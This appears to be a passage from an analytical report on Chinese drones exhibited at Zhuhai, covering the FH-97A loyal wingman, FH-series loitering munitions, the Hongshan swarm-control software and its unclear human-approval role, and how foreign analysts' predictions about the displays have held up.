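Feihong's designers probably borrowed outlines in 2021 and 2022, which they could have done from published photographs. There is no comparable evidence that they obtained the technology inside. The FH-97 has two engines where the Valkyrie has one, which TWZ attributes to the limitations of Chinese jet engines, so at least part of the interior had to be different. CeSI's *Zhuhai Airshow 2022* infers from the FH-97A's likeness to the Ghost Bat that it was mainly meant to be a wingman. That is a reasonable guess about its purpose, but a wingman's usefulness depends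 heavily on software, which a designer can't copy from a photograph.

### Loitering munitions and swarms

The FH-901 was CASC's first swarm exhibit from Feihong. It resembles the American Switchblade and was apparently once called the CH-901, which would mean CASC moved it from its CH family to its FH family. To make up for the FH-901's short range, an FH-97 would carry several of them inside it to a point near the target, where they could attack, scout or jam from several directions.

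A film of several munitions leaving a bay doesn't show a swarm in Fu Qianshao's sense, because each munition could be flying to a point chosen before take-off. CETC, by contrast, had flown a swarm by 2016.

The other FH drones had more conventional jobs. The propeller-driven FH-95, shown in 2021, was for electronic warfare and armed reconnaissance. Chen Jianguo, then Feihong's general manager, said that such drones could detect an enemy from outside its defences and join piloted aircraft in feints or in saturation attacks, which send more targets than the defenders can handle. The FH-909 is a small rotary-wing drone for slipping into hostile areas at low altitude. Its exterior changed between February 2024, when a model appeared in Riyadh, and that year's Zhuhai show. Kadidal, in *Chinese FH-909 rotary-wing UAV shows design improvements*, took this as a sign of growing maturity. It at least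 suggests that engineers were still working on the design.

Swarm software is difficult to run on small drones. 邹, 常 and colleagues (2026), in *Key Technologies for Loitering Munition Swarm Systems*, reviewed methods for sensing, planning, guidance and networking, and concluded that AI-based techniques still face challenges where computing power is low and communications are poor. A loitering munition in a war is likely to have both problems, since it has little room for a computer and the enemy will try to jam its radio. CASC would face the same difficulty if it tried to use its cheap CH-1B and CH-1C in swarms.

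### Hongshan

Feihong's Hongshan software is meant to supply the missing coordination. When the software debuted in 2024, Feihong concentrated on coordinated swarm flights. OECD's *Chinese Firm Showcases AI-Driven Autonomous Combat Drone Swarms* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, credits the system with mission planning and decision-making as well. But the entry's summary is AI-generated and spells the name "Hongzha", so it adds little to the manufacturer's claims. Neither the entry nor Liang gives the number of drones or explains whether they reacted to one another or followed preset routes.

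For 2026 Feihong has added counter-drone operations, so the same system is supposed to direct friendly drones and deal with hostile ones. Liang says it starts with three inputs: the mission's objective, information about the surroundings, and models of what each available machine can do. Hongshan combines reconnaissance and intelligence into a common picture and simulates the battle. AI then generates strike plans, and the system assesses afterwards how effective the operation was. Feihong calls this a closed loop, which normally means that the results feed into the next round of planning.

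The strike must come between the plan and the assessment. Liang mentions no point at which a person approves it, though someone may still do so. Feihong promises "effective control and traceability", and the plan for the show has people issuing commands from Zhuhai. But traceability could mean only that investigators can reconstruct a decision afterwards, and a command could be anything from searching a valley to destroying a particular vehicle, which would give people very different roles.

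The omission matters more for counter-drone work, because defenders may have only seconds to stop a group of small drones, too little time for someone to approve each shot. A person could instead authorise the system in advance to shoot at anything that meets certain conditions. Liang doesn't report which arrangement Feihong uses, or whether Hongshan controls counter-drone weapons or only tracks drones.

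Feihong's most ambitious plan for the show is to link a command centre at the venue to an aerospace base in Inner Mongolia, about 2,600 kilometres away. Commands would travel by satellite and drone data link and arrive "almost instantly". This was still a plan when Liang wrote about it, two weeks before the opening. "Almost instantly" is plausible for a single order. If the signal goes through a satellite in geostationary orbit, some 36,000 kilometres up, it takes about a quarter of a second each way. An operator would then wait at least half a second to see the effect of a correction, which is awkward when steering a fast aircraft but unimportant when sending it to a new search area.

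The military commentator Song Zhongping told Liang that Hongshan seemed to have overcome problems with communication delays, differing data formats and synchronisation between machines. He also said that the remote machines need to make some decisions themselves to compensate for the satellite delay. Designers cannot remove that delay, so they have to choose which decisions to leave to the remote machines.

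Different types of unmanned equipment are also supposed to form groups by themselves at the show and adjust to changing conditions. According to Liang, they will complete the entire operation "through closed-loop simulation". This seems to mean a simulated battle, perhaps with some real vehicles involved. It could show that the software works in Feihong's own scenario, but not that it would work against an enemy who departs from that scenario.

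Feihong also wants other manufacturers' drones to work with Hongshan and has written common standards for connecting them. Song considers this compatibility the system's real value. It depends on rivals such as AVIC adopting Feihong's standards, either willingly or because the PLA requires it, and Liang names no outside company that has adopted them.

### Can the FH-97A attack on its own?

Newdick reports that Feihong says the FH-97A can detect and engage a target by itself once a human operator has authorised the action. This claim is much more specific than state radio's "strong autonomy".

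Even the specific claim could mean at least two things. The operator might see a particular aircraft on a screen and approve an attack on it, leaving the drone to manoeuvre and fire. Or the operator might approve an attack on any enemy aircraft in an area before a target had been identified, leaving the drone to search for one, identify it and shoot. Feihong's wording lists detection among the steps that follow authorisation, which fits the second meaning better. But the wording reached English readers through a news summary and has too little detail to settle which meaning is right.

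It is also unclear whether the drone would go home, wait for the link to return or carry on with the attack if it lost contact after receiving authorisation. Deng said in 2022 that an antenna built into the skin made the FH-97A difficult to jam, but that doesn't rule out jamming, and a wingman that flies ahead of its fighter will be closer to the enemy's jammers than the fighter is.

A loyal wingman can be useful without much autonomy. TWZ argued in 2021 that a crew in a nearby fighter could direct such drones through a semi-autonomous control system, without advanced AI. Aita also describes the FH-97A as a drone controlled remotely from piloted aircraft. An FH-97A flying in formation with a J-20 would therefore be good evidence of teamwork, but it wouldn't show how much the drone was doing by itself.

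The aircraft at Zhuhai and the take-off photographs do not show whether the FH-97A's software can distinguish a fighter from an airliner, or even whether a pilot on the ground controlled the take-off.

Feihong's 2022 film shows more clearly how the company imagines the FH-97A being used. In the animation, as Domino Theory describes it, four FH-97As fly ahead of a J-20, and an American F-22 gets behind the Chinese fighter. One of the drones approaches from the side and shoots the F-22 down. An animation doesn't show that the drones can do this, and Domino Theory doesn't mention anyone in the film authorising the shot.

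A working link to Inner Mongolia would be evidence about communications but would reveal little about autonomy, since a machine that carries out every command from Zhuhai may be unable to act without one. To learn more about its autonomy, spectators would have to see what it did after Feihong cut the link.

CASC has not released footage of an FH-97A firing a weapon or flying with a piloted fighter. China has released more about the GJ-11, a stealth drone CASC didn't design. In November 2026 it publicised the GJ-11's first live-fire strike and its flights with J-16 and J-20 fighters (Newdick, 2026, *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV*). Similar footage of the FH-97A would add considerably to what CASC has shown, but a successful strike wouldn't show whether the drone found the target itself. To show that, Feihong would have to publish a test in which the drone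 faced decoys and civilian aircraft as well as real targets, with a record of every order its operators sent and every mistake it made.

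## How have observers read the displays, and were they right?

Foreign analysts were arguing about Zhuhai's drones well before CASC had much to show there. At first they disagreed about whether the models on display would ever become aircraft. Later they also asked whether CASC was exhibiting to make sales, and what the Chinese government wanted other countries to conclude. Enough time has passed to check their judgements from 2012.

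### Sceptics and optimists in 2012

A few days before the 2012 show opened, Douglas Barrie of the International Institute for Strategic Studies told FlightGlobal that China was clearly pursuing drones for many roles. He was less sure how the "modellers' paradise that is Zhuhai" related to programmes the PLA was paying for. He was judging the shows up to 2010, and the magazine estimated that the 2010 show had models of 40 to 50 drones.

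Siemon Wezeman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute thought China was willing to show designs very early, and doubted that this led to operational capability. He reasoned that a simple drone is easy to build, but a long-range one with good sensors is not, and its operators have to keep control of it in hostile surroundings. A high-altitude, long-endurance drone also needs a turbofan engine that can run for up to 24 hours, and China was known to be weak in engines.

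Neither man dismissed the drones altogether. Barrie recommended watching the BZK-005. In August 2011, pictures from northern China had shown burning wreckage, reportedly of a BZK-005, which was better evidence of a flying programme than any display model.

The journalist Wendell Minnick was more impressed by the 2012 show. In *China's Unmanned Aircraft Evolve from Figment to Reality* (2012), he wrote that Zhuhai's drones had started as figments of an engineer's imagination and had now "grown more teeth", and he singled out the CH-4 and AVIC's Wing Loong. His assessment was fair for the Wing Loong, a full-size aircraft, but premature for the CH-4, which was still a model.

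Minnick's other argument was about the number of drones on display. In *Chinese UAV Development Slowly Outpacing West* (2013), he recalled that visitors could count them on one hand in 2006, while in 2012 there were too many to count. But Shephard Media's *Airshow China 2012* (2012) reported fewer unmanned designs than in previous years. Hsu and colleagues also cite a Flight Global headline from November 2000 about a "plethora" of unmanned aircraft at Zhuhai, so 2006 may be a misleading starting point.

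Richard Bitzinger, a former CIA analyst, took a position between the two. A US Defense Department advisory board had warned that China could match or outpace American spending on drones. Bitzinger called parts of the board's report "melodramatic". He thought the Chinese were still in an exploratory phase but would keep improving (Gallo, 2012, *Analysts*, Voice of America).

Gallo also made a mistake in CASC's favor by attributing to one of its designers the remark that one drone at the show appeared to have flown 20 missions and fired 15 missiles. The designer, Li Yidong, worked for AVIC's Chengdu institute and was talking about the Wing Loong. He was only interpreting the stars and missile shapes painted on it, according to UAS Vision's *China Makes Foreign UAS Sales at Zhuhai Airshow* (2012).

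### How long did the aircraft take to fly?

One way to test the sceptics' claims is to measure the time between an aircraft's first appearance at Zhuhai and its first known flight. The table includes the Dark Sword, a stealthy combat drone from AVIC's Shenyang company, because it is the best-known exhibit to have disappeared.

| Aircraft | First shown at Zhuhai | First known flight | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
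| CH-4 | November 2012 | By December 2015, when Iraq released combat footage | About three years at most |
| CH-5 | November 2016 | August 2015 | Flew 15 months before the show |
| CH-7 | November 2018 | December 2025 | About seven years |
| CH-6 | September 2021 | None confirmed | More than five years so far |
| FH-97A | November 2022 | By 2 December 2026 | About four years at most |
| Dark Sword (AVIC) | 2006 | None known by 2012 | Missing from the next three shows |

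Wezeman's doubts fit the CH-6 and CH-7 well but the CH-5 badly. CASC's two propeller drones were flying before the show or within about three years after it, while its three jets took longer or have no confirmed flight. Someone worried about Chinese jet engines would have expected roughly this pattern. The engine may not be the main cause, though, because a stealthy, tailless aircraft is hard to design with any engine.

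The date of the CH-7's first flight is open to dispute. In *Zhuhai Reveals Evolution Of Chinese Military Aircraft*, a commentary for Aviation Week, Trimble reports that a state-sponsored documentary at the 2024 show included the prototype's first flight, a year before the one CASC announced. If the film showed a full-size CH-7 in the air, the interval falls to six years or less. However, Zhao also dates the first flight to December 2025, and the film could have contained animation or a smaller test aircraft. The official date is safer until somebody identifies the aircraft in the film.

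The photographs of the FH-97A taking off give only the latest possible date for its first flight. The aircraft more closely resembles the FH-97 mock-up of 2021, and the wait counted from that mock-up was about five years.

A long interval can mean that engineering was slow or that the maker showed its design early. CASC kept the CH-5 away from Zhuhai until it had flown but showed the CH-7 when it was little more than a shape, so part of the difference between their intervals reflects when CASC chose to publicise them. The comparison also covers only six aircraft, all of them famous, and leaves out secret programmes that are never exhibited and minor exhibits that nobody followed up. A flight also does not mean that anyone bought the aircraft or put it into service. The CH-5 did best in the table but has hardly sold.

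The Dark Sword seems to support the sceptics strongly, but other drones from the 2006 show fared better. Minnick recalled that the Dark Sword set off "wild speculation" among analysts, and Hsu and colleagues report that it was billed at airshow displays as supersonic and armed with air-to-air weapons. The BZK-005, by contrast, entered PLA service. The Soar Dragon, a high-altitude reconnaissance drone from another AVIC company, first flew in November 2009, according to an unofficial report.

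A programme can continue after its aircraft disappears from Zhuhai. In 2018 a small, unlabelled model of a stealth drone vanished from AVIC's display within hours. Four years later a full-size prototype of the same design, the CS-5000T, was at the show with its tail hidden. Trimble contrasts it with the MD-22, a hypersonic aircraft whose mock-up dominated the headlines in 2022 but had not been seen again by 2024. He calls airshow displays "sometimes unreliable indicators" of what the Chinese military plans to buy.

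Barrie's doubt was narrower than Wezeman's, and in CASC's case it has held up better. Hsu and colleagues found in June 2013 that the PLA was not yet using any drone developed by CASC. The CH-4 did become a real aircraft, but its combat record comes from Iraqi service. A drone can therefore get beyond the model stage without ever having been a PLA programme. The FH-97A might become one, if the air force markings on it are genuine.

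### Several combat drones at once

Trimble also used the 2024 show to argue that China was developing several unmanned combat aircraft in parallel. He asked why the Chinese air force, which already operated the GJ-11, would also pay for the CS-5000T, a stealthy drone of about the same weight. The US Air Force was funding competing prototypes of drones to fly with its fighters, and he suggested that China might likewise want both an advanced drone and a cheap one. The FH-97A looked like a candidate for the cheap one.

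Events since then support him on the number of aircraft. The FH-97A has flown, the GJ-11 has fired live weapons, and the air force has added the GJ-12. But these events don't show that one customer is paying for all the aircraft as part of a plan. Wezeman suggested in 2012 that the many designs at Zhuhai might reflect competition between state companies, which could still explain the FH-97A. Feihong may have built it in the hope of an order, at home or abroad.

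### An export catalogue?

CASC's own staff gave good reasons to see the stand as a sales catalogue. Huang Wei, who supervised the CH-4 programme, said at the 2012 show that CASC had developed the drone "on foreign sales". Most of the airframe was made of composite materials because the client had asked for them, which suggests that CASC had a customer in mind before it showed the model publicly. According to UAS Vision, the export versions of the CH-4 and Wing Loong lacked the satellite control link, which limited their range to comply with arms-sale rules.

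Yet Huang also recommended the CH-4 for patrols around the Diaoyu and Huangyan islands, which China disputes with Japan and the Philippines respectively. Foreign customers didn't need to hear that, so he was also speaking to people in China, even though the drone was designed for export.

Another CASC official at the show said that many Asian and African countries were interested in the company's short- and intermediate-range drones because they were portable and cheap. Potential buyers were thus asking about smaller aircraft than the CH-4, which was getting the attention. He admitted that CASC hadn't had "a big impact in the market". Newspapers reported some foreign sales at the show, but seven months later Hsu and colleagues could find no confirmation of reported Chinese drone sales to the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan.

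Minnick had told Gallo that Chinese drones would attract countries that couldn't afford American ones or weren't allowed to buy them, and they did. 施洋 (2026), in *珠海航展里的下一代空中力量*, a column for the Chinese news site Guancha, similarly writes that American export limits left a gap in the market, which the Caihong and Wing Loong families filled. China had also stayed outside the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, the two main international agreements covering drone exports.

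Bitzinger was more cautious, doubting that China would soon become the "Wal-Mart" of drones, because buyers had no proof that its drones were reliable and buying Chinese weapons had political drawbacks. Both men look sensible given the CSIS count of Caihong exports, which shows that CASC had built a real but modest export business.

The newest exhibits are harder to read as a catalogue. Zhao calls the CH-9 the academy's "other flagship export model", which implies that the CH-7 is one too, although it has no known buyer. Liang and Fan (2026), in *China's homegrown aviation prowess on full display at Airshow China 2026*, describe the hardware at the show as "export-ready", which does not mean that anyone has ordered it. A Saudi exhibitor told 黄 and 于 on the opening day that his company was interested in Chinese drones, but he had also come to sell his own products, which included swarm technology.

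The contract totals announced at the show are little help in judging drone sales. Chinese state television put contracts at the 2024 show at more than 280 billion yuan, according to The Aviationist's *All the Highlights of the 2024 China Airshow* (2024), but that total doesn't separate drones from airliners. On the first day of the 2026 show, the planemaker COMAC announced orders for more than 200 commercial jets, all from Chinese airlines and leasing companies. Analysts in AsiaOne's *China touts new era of military capability at air show* (2026) see the event as more about strategic signalling than deals, and large totals are consistent with that view because they can include domestic airliner orders.

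### A message about Chinese power

Exhibitors seem to have become more careful about naming the enemy between the 2010 and 2012 shows. In 2010 Minnick saw videos and murals of Chinese drones attacking American aircraft carriers, in some cases swarming over them "like angry bees". In 2012 he found only one hint of such an attack, an entry in an AVIC design competition in which an imaginary drone targeted a Russian carrier. CASIC's mural no longer showed American ships.

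Since then, observers have drawn conclusions from the aircraft themselves. Janes (2022) took China's willingness to expose its most advanced designs to public scrutiny as a sign of growing maturity. That reading is persuasive for the J-20 fighter, which landed at Zhuhai for the first time that year, but much less so for the FH-97A, which Janes listed among the new technologies although it was only a model. In 2024 the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cited firmer evidence in the J-15T, a fighter already operating from China's carriers, but CASC had no part in that aircraft.

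At the 2026 opening, the air force commander Wang Gang said his service had "entered a new era of capability". His audience included uniformed US Air Force officers and military representatives from Russia, Iran and Turkey. A Global Times editorial, quoted in ABC News' *China displays its growing military capabilities at its largest air show* (2026), said the jets and warships were "not props for military intimidation". These statements are compatible, because a government can want its neighbours to notice its strength without wanting to look like an aggressor. The message also appeals to a domestic audience. One local visitor told the Associated Press that he had come to see how much the air force had improved, and that he was proud of it.

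Chinese commentators see a newer emphasis in the 2026 show on how systems work together. The military commentator Shi Hong argues in Global Times' *Airshow China* (2026) that past shows mostly advertised the specifications of single aircraft, while recent ones present connected systems. His examples include unmanned wingmen flying ahead of fighters, and human operators directing humanoid robots that command robot dogs. Huang and Yu likewise say the show used to be about what China could build and is now also about how those things work together. Deng sees the same shift in the Caihong display, along with more attention to cost and mass production.

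This is probably right as a description of how the exhibitors arrange their stands, but the idea isn't new. CASIC's 2010 mural and CASC's 2021 film of the FH-97 already showed machines working together. Putting machines side by side also doesn't show that they can exchange data in a war. None of the debut hardware that Shi names is a CASC drone, so CASC's claim to sell connected systems depends largely on Hongshan. The most useful evidence would be another company's drone accepting commands from Hongshan.
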